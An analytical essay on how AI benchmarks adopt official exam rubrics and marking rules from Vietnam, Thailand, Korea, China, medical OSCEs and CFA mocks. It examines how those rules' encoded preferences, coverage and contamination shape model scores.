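# AI benchmarks built on official examination rubrics: the standards they encode, what they cover, and whether models have seen the exams

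## How an official exam becomes an AI benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a fixed way of scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many benchmarks take both the questions and the scoring from exams that people sit. An *examination board* is any public or professional body that sets such an exam and decides how to mark it, such as an education ministry, a bar council, a medical school or an agency that certifies teachers. The board's *marking rule* determines how many marks a candidate's answers earn, including partly correct ones. Its *rubric* for a question is the full written standard for marking it, made up of the reference answer and any criteria and levels of performance the board has written.

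Early exam benchmarks consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions, because a program can check the answers against a key. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and other researchers soon built national counterparts from Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Brazilian material. Written answers were harder to use because a person had to mark them. From about 2023, researchers increasingly used a *judge model*, a language model that marks other models' answers against a rubric. This made benchmarks of essays, proofs and short written answers practical.

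### What a board publishes

An exam board issues a question paper, an answer key for closed questions, and a mark scheme for written answers, which contains the instructions its markers follow. Some boards also publish an examiners' report on where candidates went wrong and a score distribution with the number of candidates at each mark. The College Board's *AP African American Studies Exam Questions* is a typical American set, with downloadable questions, scoring guidelines, sample responses and score distributions for the three most recent years. Utter (2024), in *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*, reviews the work of 61,252 candidates on one of the same board's mechanics papers and describes their typical errors. The mean score was 3.50 out of 5, and 28.5% of candidates reached the top score.

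Exam boards differ a good deal in how much they release. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes a tradition of publishing past papers so that students can see what examiners will assess and how. English boards write new papers for each session and rarely reuse a question, so they lose little by publishing. The CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals, draws its questions from a pool. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the institute does not disclose the share of correct answers needed to pass.

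Even an exam board that publishes a lot of material may release little guidance on marking written answers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, converted 164 sets of papers from Taiwan's national exams. Of the 310 questions that needed a judge, only 57 came with two or more marking criteria. Another 221 had a single criterion, and 32 had at most a reference answer. The boards release no key for essays and translations.

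### Points, criteria and levels

In *points-based* marking, the marker gives a mark for each required element in the answer. Suppose a two-mark question asks which gas plants give off in sunlight and by what process. "Oxygen" earns one mark and "photosynthesis" the other. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because they have a single element and leave the marker no judgement to make. Short answers still require some decisions in advance. For the answer "oxygen", Williamson notes, the principal examiner has to decide which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol will do.

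In *criterion-based* marking, an examiner marks each aspect of an answer separately. The International Baccalaureate's *Assessment principles and practices* (2026) gives the example of an essay marked for grammar, accuracy of key facts, structure and the quality of the conclusion. If each criterion carried five marks, an essay with 5 for grammar, 2 for facts, 4 for structure and 3 for its conclusion would get 14 out of 20. The criteria should be independent so that a student doesn't get credit twice for the same merit.

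In *level-based* marking, the examiner decides which description of a whole standard of work best fits an answer, then picks a mark from that level's range. AQA, an English exam board, tells markers in its *Mark scheme* (2023) to start at the lowest level and move up until the descriptions stop fitting. In the International Baccalaureate's printed example, 15 marks are divided into five bands of three. An answer in the 7–9 band "contains analysis, although this analysis lacks development". The corresponding line for the 10–12 band differs only in calling the analysis "critical", though other lines in the two bands differ more. To apply that adjective, examiners rely on a *tacit standard*, meaning what trained examiners apply beyond the written rubric. They learn it from past marking and from standardisation, the training sessions in which a board aligns its markers with the principal examiner.

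Boards also mix these methods. A common hybrid has several criteria, each with its own ladder of levels.

### From PDF to score

Benchmark builders have to match each exam paper with the right answer key. Vietnam's education ministry distributes 24 or 48 variants of each paper in its high school graduation exam. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that in 15 of the 20 cases where they had the keys, the variants fell into groups with entirely different content. A builder who uses the wrong variant's key will mark correct answers as wrong. Builders may also need to collect papers quickly. For *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) gathered the papers of China's university entrance exam as soon as it ended, so that they could test existing models on new questions.

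Next, the builder splits each document into separate questions. Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) did this in *BLUEX v2* for the written entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. Software extracted text and images from the PDFs and split the text into questions. Four people then corrected misread characters and wrong splits, and removed duplicates and the long essay task. Of 470 candidate questions, 395 remained, with 919 subquestions in total. Some builders also translate the questions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test translated from the original PDFs of the Chilean education ministry's exams for teachers.

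The next step is to pair each question with its answer or rubric. The Chilean answers were in separate documents, as were some of the Brazilian ones, which Santos and colleagues matched to the questions by position. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built EDU 1.0, the benchmark in *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, from teacher-entry exams in the United States, China and India. They kept a question only if they could verify its original purpose and scoring criteria. Lin uses a strong language model to extract each question and its rubric together in a single pass through the source files.

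The model's exam starts to differ from the candidate's when the builder gives the questions to the model. Santos and colleagues replaced every image with a written description so that text-only models could take part, and left out 39 subquestions whose official answers contained images. When a model returned nothing because of a technical error, they gave it zero. The top model failed this way on 0.68% of subquestions (about six of the remaining 880). This lowers its score by roughly 0.06 points on a ten-point scale, a small loss unrelated to its knowledge of subjects such as Brazilian history or physics.

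Marking can go three ways:

- By key. A program extracts the chosen option from the model's reply and compares it with the official one. Li and colleagues count a reply as wrong if the program cannot find an option in it.
- By human examiners. Lei and colleagues gave written answers to 54 experienced markers of the Chinese exam without telling them that the answers came from AI.
- By judge model. This is now the usual choice for written answers, because it is cheap and fast.

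Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, used all three marking methods on material for the CFA's final level. They marked multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and had GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader each mark the same essay answers from 23 models. The human gave 5.6 points more on average, so a benchmark's results depend partly on who or what marks the answers. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark, and the International Baccalaureate keeps human examiners wherever marking needs judgement, so neither would accept a judge model's score alone for a student's essay, even under an official rubric.

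The last step is to combine the marks, and the choice of weights can change which model ranks higher. Li and colleagues report two averages over their 10,012 questions. The plain average counts every question equally, so the 117 written questions from the American exams make up 1.2% of the total. The balanced average gives each country a third and divides that third equally between the question types the country uses, so the same 117 questions make up 16.7%, about fourteen times as much. Google's Gemma 4 26B beats the smaller Gemma 4 12B by 78.8 to 75.7 on the plain average but loses by 77.5 to 79.0 on the balanced one.

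### Four degrees of "official"

Benchmark builders use the word "official" for different arrangements. At its strictest, it means that the questions, answers and marking rule all come from the exam board. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, took 21 exams that Vietnamese candidates sat in 2025 and 2026 and used the ministry's answers for all 632 questions. They also applied the ministry's marking rule, which gives a single joint mark for a candidate's verdicts on four true/false statements.

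Some benchmarks use official practice material instead of past papers. The American part of EDU 1.0 consists of 1,903 questions for the Praxis tests, which many American states require of new teachers. Li and colleagues took them from study guides by ETS, the organisation that runs the tests, and from publicly available preparation materials. Such questions show what ETS wants candidates to practise, but no cohort sat them as a single exam, and there are far more of them than in any one paper. EDU 1.0 also mixes types of source, since its written Chinese questions come from past papers.

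Mock exams written in a board's style are further removed from the official exam, and most studies of the CFA exams rely on mocks of some kind. Official questions for the final level have not been public since 2018, so Shetty and colleagues used mock papers with answers and grading rubrics from AnalystPrep, a preparation company. An expert reviewed them for fit with the curriculum. Yao and colleagues used 1,560 multiple-choice questions from mocks written by the CFA Institute itself, which puts their study closer to official practice material. A headline that mentions only the "CFA exam" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mock.

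The questions and expected answers in BLUEX v2 are official, but a language model generated the criteria the judge uses to award marks. Santos and colleagues state that these are not the universities' own rubrics. The questions are more official than AnalystPrep's, but the marking standard has a weaker claim to the exam board's authority than the ministry's rule in Vietnam. A benchmark's exam paper, answers and marking rule can therefore differ in how official they are.

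### What a score is meant to measure, and what can spoil it

The *construct* is the ability that a test is meant to measure, such as readiness to teach or competence in managing investments. *Coverage* is the share of the construct that the questions and criteria reach. If teaching consisted of ten equally important skills and a written paper tested six of them, coverage would be 60%. Nobody can list a profession's skills that neatly, so estimates of coverage are open to dispute. When coverage is incomplete, a model can get a perfect mark without showing that it has the whole ability.

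Developers train language models on enormous collections of text. The *training cutoff* is the date after which, according to the developer, the collection contains little or no new text. *Contamination* is a model's exposure to test material, or to close derivatives such as a worked solution on a revision website, that makes its score a misleading measure of the construct. Similarly, a student who memorised the answer key to last year's chemistry paper would get full marks on it, but the score would not show how much chemistry they knew. Developers seldom let outsiders inspect the training data, so researchers often use a *contamination probe*, which tests the model itself for signs of exposure.

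### Why builders choose official rubrics

Official standards have an authority that a research team cannot give its own benchmark. Li and colleagues argue that teacher-entry exams define what a new teacher must know and how examiners judge the answers. They contrast these exams with earlier education benchmarks, which often relied on small sets of invented tasks, including one with 198 machine-written examples. They treat the exams as proxies for professional competence, not as direct measures of classroom effectiveness.

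Live exams also come with a human comparison group, which may be their most useful feature, because a raw mark means little alone. In Vietnam's economics and law exam, a score of 6.00 out of 10 was higher than 8% of candidates' scores in 2025 and 74% in 2026, because the second paper was much harder. Using the ministry's score distributions, Nguyen and colleagues placed the open model Qwen3.5-27B above 99.95% of the 1.13 million people who took mathematics in 2025, but above only 77% of those who took history. Mock exams lack this comparison group, so to say whether a model "passed" the CFA exams, Yao and colleagues had to use a pass mark that earlier researchers had estimated from discussions in online forums.

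Using official exams also saves money. According to Lei and colleagues, the experts who write China's entrance exam spend two months each year in a sealed environment to produce 490 new questions. Benchmark builders get these questions free every summer. Lin's division of labour also lowers the cost of marking written answers, because an expensive model extracts the rubric once and cheap models do all the marking.

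Finally, an exam board writes the criteria, not the researchers building the benchmark. Researchers who write their own rubric can unintentionally favour a particular model's strengths, whereas a board writing a mark scheme for teenagers has no such model in mind. Using the board's criteria helps avoid this bias, but it doesn't make the rubric neutral. Williamson quotes the assessment researchers Jo-Anne Baird and Beth Black, who hold that "examiners assign scores on the basis of their values", which they draw from their discipline, their understanding of how people learn it and their culture. An *encoded preference* is a choice in a marking rule or rubric about what deserves credit that another competent body could have made differently. A benchmark that adopts the rule or rubric also adopts that preference.

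## Preferences built into marking rules

A marking rule encodes a preference if another competent examining body could have chosen a different rule without either body being wrong. In the two-mark question about the gas that plants give off, for example, one exam board gives a mark for "oxygen" even if the candidate never names photosynthesis. Another board could refuse any credit unless both words appear, because a pupil can memorise the name of a gas without understanding plants.

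Other things can also change a candidate's mark, and they need different remedies:

- The key may contain an error. If it lists "carbon dioxide" as the gas, no competent biologist would defend it, and the board should correct the key and re-mark the papers.
- A judge model may be biased. Suppose it gives the second mark to long answers that never mention photosynthesis. The rule gives no credit for length, so the fault is in the judge, and the benchmark builder can replace it.
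- An examiner may be personally severe, for example by rejecting a misspelling that the principal examiner accepts. Boards reduce such differences through standardisation.

A preference in a marking rule would remain even if the key were correct and every marker applied the rule perfectly. The candidate who wrote only "oxygen" would still get one mark from the first board and none from the second.

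When a rubric is vague and examiners rely on an unwritten standard, it is harder to tell how much of a low mark comes from the board's preference and how much from the examiner's own.

### How Vietnam prices partial knowledge

Since 2025, Vietnam's high school graduation exam has included questions in most subjects where the candidate marks each of four statements true or false. For each question, a candidate with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 correct answers earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. The first correct answer adds 0.10 points, while the fourth adds 0.50.

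The ministry could instead have used proportional credit, with 0.25 points for each correct verdict, or an all-or-nothing rule, with points only when all four verdicts are correct.

| Correct verdicts | Ministry's rule | Proportional credit | All or nothing | Chance when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 4/16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 6/16 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 4/16 |
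| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1/16 |

The last column is for a candidate who flips a coin for every statement. There are 16 equally likely patterns of right and wrong verdicts, and six of them, for example, contain exactly two right ones. Multiplying each mark by its chance gives the guesser's expected mark under the ministry's rule:

(1 × 0 + 4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00) / 16 = 4.90 / 16 = 0.30625

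The same guesser would average 0.50 points under proportional credit and 0.0625 under all-or-nothing marking. Compared with an ordinary four-option question, the ministry's rule lowers the chance of guessing a full mark from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16, but raises a guesser's average score from 25% to about 31% of the available marks.

Officials presented the new exam partly as a defence against guessing. Báo Hải Dương's *Graduation exam will reduce the probability of getting points* (2024) reports that Nguyễn Ngọc Hà, a deputy director at the ministry, told a workshop that the expected mark from random answers would fall from 2.5 out of 10 to 1.975 in mathematics and 2.35 in the other multiple-choice subjects. The mathematics figure is the sum of 0.75 points from twelve four-option questions, 1.225 from four true/false questions and nothing from six short-answer questions.

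The history paper, by contrast, has 24 four-option questions, four true/false questions and no short answers, according to Le's *The Ministry of Education and Training of Vietnam to issue the structure*. Random guessing therefore earns an average of 1.50 + 1.225 = 2.725 points, more than under the old exam. Nguyen and colleagues get the same figure for five subjects in all. Where the expected mark does fall, the short-answer questions cause the drop, as Hà himself said.

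The rule itself needs a different justification. Hà said the true/false format and its scoring would separate candidates more sharply, and the newspaper Công Thương adds that a candidate needs all-round knowledge to get full marks. Both are reasonable aims, but another ministry could reasonably care more about giving credit for whatever a pupil does know.

### The same number right, different marks

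Nguyen and colleagues measure the effect of this preference with what they call the shortfall. For each true/false question, they take the mark that proportional credit would give and subtract the mark that the ministry gives. They then average over all the questions:

shortfall = average of (0.25 × number of correct verdicts − ministry's mark)

The shortfall is zero only if every question is entirely right or entirely wrong. A question with two or three correct verdicts loses the most, 0.25 points.

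On the 2026 biology paper, Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of the 16 statements correctly. It got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right on the four questions, so it scored 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.75 points. Another set of answers also had 11 correct verdicts, but with 2, 4, 1 and 4 right on the four questions, it scored 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 2.35 points. With proportional credit, both would have scored 2.75.

For the second set of answers, the researchers repeated the same four verdicts for every question without looking at the exam paper. They argue that an institution using a rule like this one declines to give marks for knowledge it can't rely on. This has some merit, since somebody who gets whole problems right is often more useful than somebody who is nearly right about everything. But here the fixed answers were fully correct on two questions by luck, and they outscored a model that had been given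 the questions. With only four such questions on a paper, getting every part of one right is weak evidence that a candidate fully knows the material.

The string also gained marks from an unintended imbalance in the official keys. The pattern "true, true, false, false" was the answer to 14.5% of the questions, compared with 6.25% if all sixteen patterns were equally common. In mathematics, the first statement was true in every question in both years. This is a defect in how the exam writers arranged the statements, and they could easily fix it without changing the marking rule.

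### What the Vietnamese rule does to model scores

Nguyen and colleagues named their benchmark THPT-Ladder, after the Vietnamese abbreviation for upper secondary school. They gave eight models all 632 items in Vietnamese, with the accompanying figures. Three of the models have downloadable weights, and the other five are closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. True/false questions appear in ten of the 11 subjects, where they make up four of the 22 to 28 scored questions on an exam paper but carry 4 of its 10 points.

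| Model | Statements judged correctly | Points per true/false question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6% | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

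Weaker models mostly lose more because they get more questions only partly right. But Claude Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Qwen3.5-27B despite judging more statements correctly, because its errors were spread over more questions. A model with Sonnet 5's accuracy could score anywhere from 0.869 to 0.932 points per question, depending on how its errors cluster.

The benchmark has 84 true/false questions, so the reversal means that Sonnet 5 got about three more statements right but finished about a quarter of a point behind in total. These differences are far too small to show which model is better, but the reversal does show that the order of two close models can depend on how partly correct answers are marked.

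The effect is larger when the researchers compare models with people. On the 2025 history paper, which 481,293 candidates took, proportional credit would have put Qwen3.5-27B at the 90th percentile instead of the 77th, ahead of roughly 60,000 more people. Many candidates have similar marks, so a small loss of marks can drop a candidate many places, and near the middle of the distribution a quarter of a point moves a candidate several percentiles. A benchmark builder who used the official questions with proportional credit and quoted the official percentiles would be comparing the model with people marked under a harsher rule.

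### Conclusions and reasons at the Thai bar

Vietnam's rule concerns the number of correct verdicts, but essay rubrics also have to weigh different kinds of merit against each other. The Thai Bar Council's grading regulation does this. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) provides an English translation. The examiner places an answer in a tier by comparing its conclusion with the reference answer and judging its reasoning, then picks a mark out of 10 from that tier's range.

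| Tier | Conclusion | Reasoning | Mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Differs from reference answer | Unusable | 0 |
| 2 | Differs | Somewhat acceptable | 1–2 |
| 3 | Differs | Good | 2–4 |
| 4 | Matches reference answer | Unusable | 0–1 |
| 5 | Matches | Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| 6 | Matches | Acceptable | 5–6 |
| 7 | Matches | Good | 7–8 |
| 8 | Matches | Very good | 9–10 |

If a question raises several issues, the examiner marks each one separately in this way. The regulation doesn't define the difference between "somewhat acceptable" and "acceptable" reasoning, and trained examiners sometimes interpret it differently.

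A wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points, while a right conclusion with unusable reasoning earns 0 or 1. The Bar Council evidently doesn't want to license people who guess the outcome of a case. A benchmark that kept the questions and reference answers but checked only the conclusions would reverse this order, counting a lucky guess as correct and a well-argued mistake as wrong.

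But the conclusion alone is also worth 3 to 6 points, because a candidate who reasons well gets 7 or 8 points for the official conclusion and 2 to 4 for any other.

The marking rule penalizes a lawyer who argues a defensible minority view well. In one question from the Thai study, a company has replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette hasn't published it yet. Two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The reference answer is that the company must pay because the seller acted in good faith. Suppose some serious lawyers hold instead that a seller who could have checked the register but didn't was not acting in good faith. Even if a candidate argues this carefully, the examiner can give at most 4 out of 10 because the conclusion differs from the reference answer.

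Very good reasoning that reaches a different conclusion earns no extra credit, because the marking rules have no tier for it. A session of the bar exam has ten questions, and the pass mark is roughly half. A candidate who argued minority positions well throughout would get at most 40 out of 100 and fail.

A law faculty could reasonably mark the reasoning alone instead, or write reference answers that accept every defensible conclusion. But I think the Bar Council's regulation suits an exam that people must pass to become judges in Thailand, because people who go to court need to be able to predict what a judge will decide. A benchmark that reports the same marks as "legal reasoning", however, would be treating agreement with the reference answer as part of reasoning.

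### Weights and scales in a Korean writing rubric

When a rubric has many criteria, its preferences are spread across the weights and scales, and the total score doesn't show them. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) breaks down one such total. Three students of Korean language and literature marked 30 argumentative essays, six by school pupils and 24 by four models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) writing as elementary, middle or high school pupils.

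The study adapted its rubric of 16 criteria, worth 100 points in total, from an official framework by the National Institute of Korean Language, but changed it a lot. Expression was worth 50 of the 100 points, compared with 10 of 45 in the official version, and the study added two creativity criteria worth a combined 20 points. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how the institute would mark these essays.

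The model essays averaged 71.79 points and the pupils' essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Spelling and standard usage accounted for 4.72 points of the gap and a suitably formal register for 3.47, together 44.7% of it. The pupils scored higher on creative content, by 3.06 points, and on natural Korean phrasing, by 1.18.

The scales behind these numbers are coarse. For spelling, an essay gets 10 points if errors make up less than 1% of its words, 5 points from 1% to just under 3%, and 0 above that. In a 500-word essay, a fifth error lowers the score from 10 to 5. All 72 spelling ratings of model essays were at the maximum, so the criterion couldn't distinguish between the models. The scale for creative content is even coarser, with printed scores of 10 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The 10 points for a single "yes" exceed the average gap between model and pupil essays at high school level, which was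 8.63 points.

Based on the criterion averages, the models would have beaten the pupils by almost as much, about 18.9 points, if Expression had counted for 10 parts in 45, as in the official framework, and the other criteria had kept their relative weights. Without the two creativity criteria the study added, the gap would grow to nearly 28 points out of 100. So the study's changes to the official framework helped the pupils, if anything.

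Park and Han also tried equal weights for all 16 criteria and equal weights for content, organisation and expression. The pupils came last both times. For them to draw level, the two creativity criteria and natural phrasing would have to carry about 61% of the marks, up from 25%. Somebody who cares mostly about originality and a natural voice could defend such a rubric, and the pupils could win under it. But readers barely agreed on those three criteria, so the result would depend heavily on who did the marking. One reader gave every model a higher average for natural phrasing than the pupils, and another gave every model a lower one.

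The sample is also small, and the markers weren't fully blind. They had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they marked it. The study is good evidence about how this rubric turns strengths into points, but much weaker evidence about whether models write better than Korean pupils.

The markers used the same rubric for every age group, and the gap shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high school level. An exam board that marked ten-year-olds against the standard expected at their age might have found a smaller gap among the youngest.

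### A standard that nobody applies any more

The Korean rubric departs from its official source, whereas the essay rubrics in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follow theirs closely. The paper's benchmark has 400 questions built around the imperial examinations, which China used to select officials for some 1,300 years until it abolished them in 1905. In 40 of the questions, the model has to write an essay as a candidate of the Qing dynasty, the last to hold the exams. Historians based the rubrics for these essays on the dynasty's own regulations.

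The essay must follow the "eight-legged" form, with a prescribed sequence of opening sections. In one printed rubric, a candidate earns three points for writing one of these sections in the voice of the Sage (Confucius or another authority) rather than their own. The Korean rubric rewards nearly the opposite, giving up to 20 points for creativity.

The penalties are much larger than the rewards. An essay that departs from the style of the period loses 40 points, and one that breaks the examination's norms loses 60. Using a character from an emperor's name is one such breach, because it could get a real candidate disqualified. If the criteria for an essay are worth 100 points and a model earns 90, one forbidden character lowers its score to 30%. This rule imitates the original examination imperfectly, because the benchmark's instructions require models to replace forbidden characters with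 pinyin, a romanisation that did not yet exist.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored highest on these essays, with 87.08 out of 100. On the other 360 questions, which ask for definitions, facts and historical argument, it scored 17.71, and no model reached 30. Present-day historians wrote the rubrics for those questions around their own priorities, such as giving five points for bringing in current scholarship and one for an overall evaluation. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the criteria differ, but they suggest that models meet detailed rules of form more easily than they meet a modern historian's standards.

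Nobody today thinks an essay is worse for containing a character from an emperor's name, but the rubric still makes sense for Gao and colleagues, who want to know whether a model can place itself in a past institution. The score of 87.08 would be misleading as a measure of good Chinese prose, however faithfully the rubric follows the Qing regulations.

### Is a preference a flaw?

A critic of official rubrics might argue as follows:

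1. Another competent body could have written the marking rule differently.
2. Under the other rule, the same answers would have earned different marks.
3. So the marks partly reflect the rule, and not the ability of whoever gave the answers.
4. A test is flawed to the extent that its marks reflect anything other than ability.

It would follow that every encoded preference is a flaw.

Another body could, by definition, have chosen differently, but whether the marks would differ, and by how much, has to be tested. Qwen3.5-27B loses 13 percentile places in history under the Vietnamese rule, but gets full marks in mathematics in 2025 under any of the three rules in the table above. In the Korean study, the size of the gap depends on the weights, but its direction stays the same under every alternative that Park and Han tried.

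The weakest step is the inference that different marks mean a distorted measure of ability. It assumes a single ability that we could in principle measure without deciding how to value partly correct answers. Two pupils could each get 12 of 16 statements right across four questions, one by getting three right in every question and the other by getting three questions completely right and the fourth completely wrong. The ministry's rule gives them 2.00 and 3.00 points. If the exam is meant to measure how many facts a pupil knows, the two are equal and the rule distorts the result. If it is meant to measure the ability to deal with a whole problem, the second pupil is better, and proportional credit would hide this.

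Part of the objection still holds. On the biology paper, the rule ranked a fixed string with no ability of either kind above a model that had some. Evidence like this can show that a rule is a bad measure even of what its authors care about.

The last premise is correct if "ability" means what somebody claims to measure, which may differ from what the exam board set out to measure. The Thai regulation may suit the selection of judges but be a poor guide to whether a model can help a lawyer argue against the settled view. In that case the flaw is in the benchmark builder's claim about the score, and rewriting the claim would fix it without changing the regulation.

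A more general reply to the critic, which I find convincing, is that every marking rule has to assign some value to partial knowledge. A candidate who gets three of the four statements right must receive some mark, such as 0, 0.50 or 0.75, and choosing any of these means judging how much three correct verdicts are worth.

Flat accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, also requires a choice, because somebody has to decide what counts as an item. Qwen3.5-27B's answers to the Vietnamese true/false questions score 92.6% if each statement is an item, and 81.0% if each question is an item and has to be entirely correct. Under the ministry's rule, the same answers score 88.4%.

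Ordinary multiple-choice accuracy also favours guessing. A wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so a model that always guesses does better on average than one that leaves a question blank when it doesn't know the answer. On a four-option question worth one mark, a board could instead deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so that a random guess would have an expected score of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0, the same as a blank. A hospital that wanted to know when a model's answers were safe to use might well prefer the deduction.

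This reply doesn't make all rules equally good. Every rule has preferences, so a critic has to say which rule would be better and for what purpose. Builders can make such disputes easier to settle by scoring the same answers under several defensible rules. On THPT-Ladder, InternVL3.5-8B comes last of the eight models under both the ministry's rule and proportional credit, so readers can see that it is the weakest without deciding how much credit a partly correct answer deserves. They do have to decide that to rank Claude Sonnet 5 against Qwen3.5-27B on the true/false questions.

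## Where examination standards differ from professional practice

Most people who read a benchmark score want to know whether the model could do legal, medical or financial work. Getting from "scores well under the board's rubric" to "does the work well" takes three premises:

1. The rubric rewards what practice needs.
2. Exam conditions resemble working conditions.
3. What a mark implies about a human candidate also holds for a model.

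For a written driving test, the first premise mostly holds, because questions about road signs reward knowledge that drivers need. The second doesn't, because drivers have to react to signs at speed and the test gives them a minute to think. The third fails badly, because a language model that passes may be unable to see the road or turn a wheel, which a person who passes can almost certainly do.

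### Checklists and experienced doctors

Medical schools test practical skills in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move between stations, each with a short task such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. At many stations, the examiner ticks items off a checklist of what the candidate should ask or do.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) found that at two psychiatry stations, examiners' overall ratings rose with the candidates' expertise, but checklist scores did not. One plausible explanation is that experienced doctors need fewer questions. Suppose a checklist for a patient with low mood gives one mark for each of 20 questions. A student who asks 18 of them gets 18 marks, while a psychiatrist who suspects an underactive thyroid after four questions and asks five more to check gets 9.

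If this happened generally, the first premise would fail for the people whose work we most want a model to match. Wood and Pugh doubted that two psychiatry stations could support such a general claim. In 2019 they reported on 27 stations from an exam for hospital doctors in their first four years of specialist training. Ratings and checklist scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings alone rose at only one.

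This is a much wider range of tasks, and it removes most of the support for a general rule. But all of these doctors were still in training, so the result doesn't show whether checklists undervalue doctors with twenty years of experience. Opinion is also still divided. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* concludes that ratings of broad areas of skill separate levels of competence more accurately, though it considers both methods useful.

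A better checklist can answer part of the objection. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) took lists of about 20 items for six cases, written by staff at four Chicago-area medical schools, and compared them with lists of only the items that help a doctor choose between competing diagnoses. Earlier research on physical examinations had found that scores from such selective lists generalise better. In the example above, a list of the nine questions that separate depression from thyroid disease would give the psychiatrist full marks.

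Exam boards can also give important items more weight. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, rescored a final-year exam at the University of Leeds without its weights. The result changed for eight candidates, or 3% of the year, with five now meeting the standard and three no longer meeting it. The researchers estimate that these eight amount to about 30% of the borderline group, for whom the exam matters most. The weighted scores agreed more closely with the examiners' overall grades than the unweighted scores did.

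A checklist that rewards thoroughness is more likely to overrate a language model than to underrate it, because a model can list 18 possible questions in one paragraph, with no patient present and no time limit. Checklists of discriminating items would therefore be even more useful for models than for students.

Other tasks suit a fixed standard well. *Overview of the ClinicalSkillQA 2026 Shared Task* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of medical students performing three emergency procedures, including resuscitation. The model has to put shuffled frames into the correct order. An expert using a defibrillator follows much the same steps as a careful beginner, so a standard sequence leaves out little that matters in practice.

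### Correct in one country, at one date

A rubric based on one health system's guidance can reward an answer that would be wrong in another. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, asked practising clinicians to write five difficult scenarios in their own specialties. The rubrics have 184 criteria, weighted from 1 to 5, and rely mainly on British and American guidance. Ismail and colleagues warn that this guidance may not transfer to other health systems.

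In one scenario, a patient with a ruptured aorta is in a district hospital that has no vascular surgeon. The rubric requires a clear statement that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops during the transfer. This follows consensus guidance about an emergency that patients very rarely survive. If another country's rules required the ambulance crew to attempt resuscitation, a model that gave the correct answer for that country would lose marks.

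Another scenario concerns a woman with pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and severe asthma. The rubric treats the drug labetalol as a first-line option whose benefits the doctor must weigh against the risk to her breathing. All three models tested, GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, simply ruled it out. Weighing risks is good practice anywhere, but the first-choice drug depends on the guideline. If a national guideline recommended a different drug first, a good plan might hardly mention labetalol.

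The study's rubric format can record which guideline a criterion comes from, so a hospital in Kenya or Japan could find the criteria based on British guidance, replace them and score the same answers again. This could help show how many marks depend on geography, which the study doesn't measure.

In law, the reference answer depends on the date as well as the country. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai case in which an insured woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim under the law in force at the time. Parliament later added siblings to the list of heirs. A model using the current text answered that the sister should receive the money, which would be right for a death today but was wrong for this case.

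Of 156,650 Thai decisions that the researchers checked, 50.7% cite law that has since changed. They gave 13 models the right sections in either the current or the historical version, and marked the answers out of 10. Scores averaged 0.25 points lower with the current version than with the historical one where Parliament had amended a section, and 0.79 points lower where it had repealed one. Amendments that changed only the wording did not lower scores.

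Exam boards can avoid some of these problems by supplying the law themselves. Some California bar exam questions are set in the fictional State of Columbia, where candidates must use the materials in the question and ignore any real statutes they know. These questions test whether candidates can apply unfamiliar law, but not whether they know which law applies to a real client.

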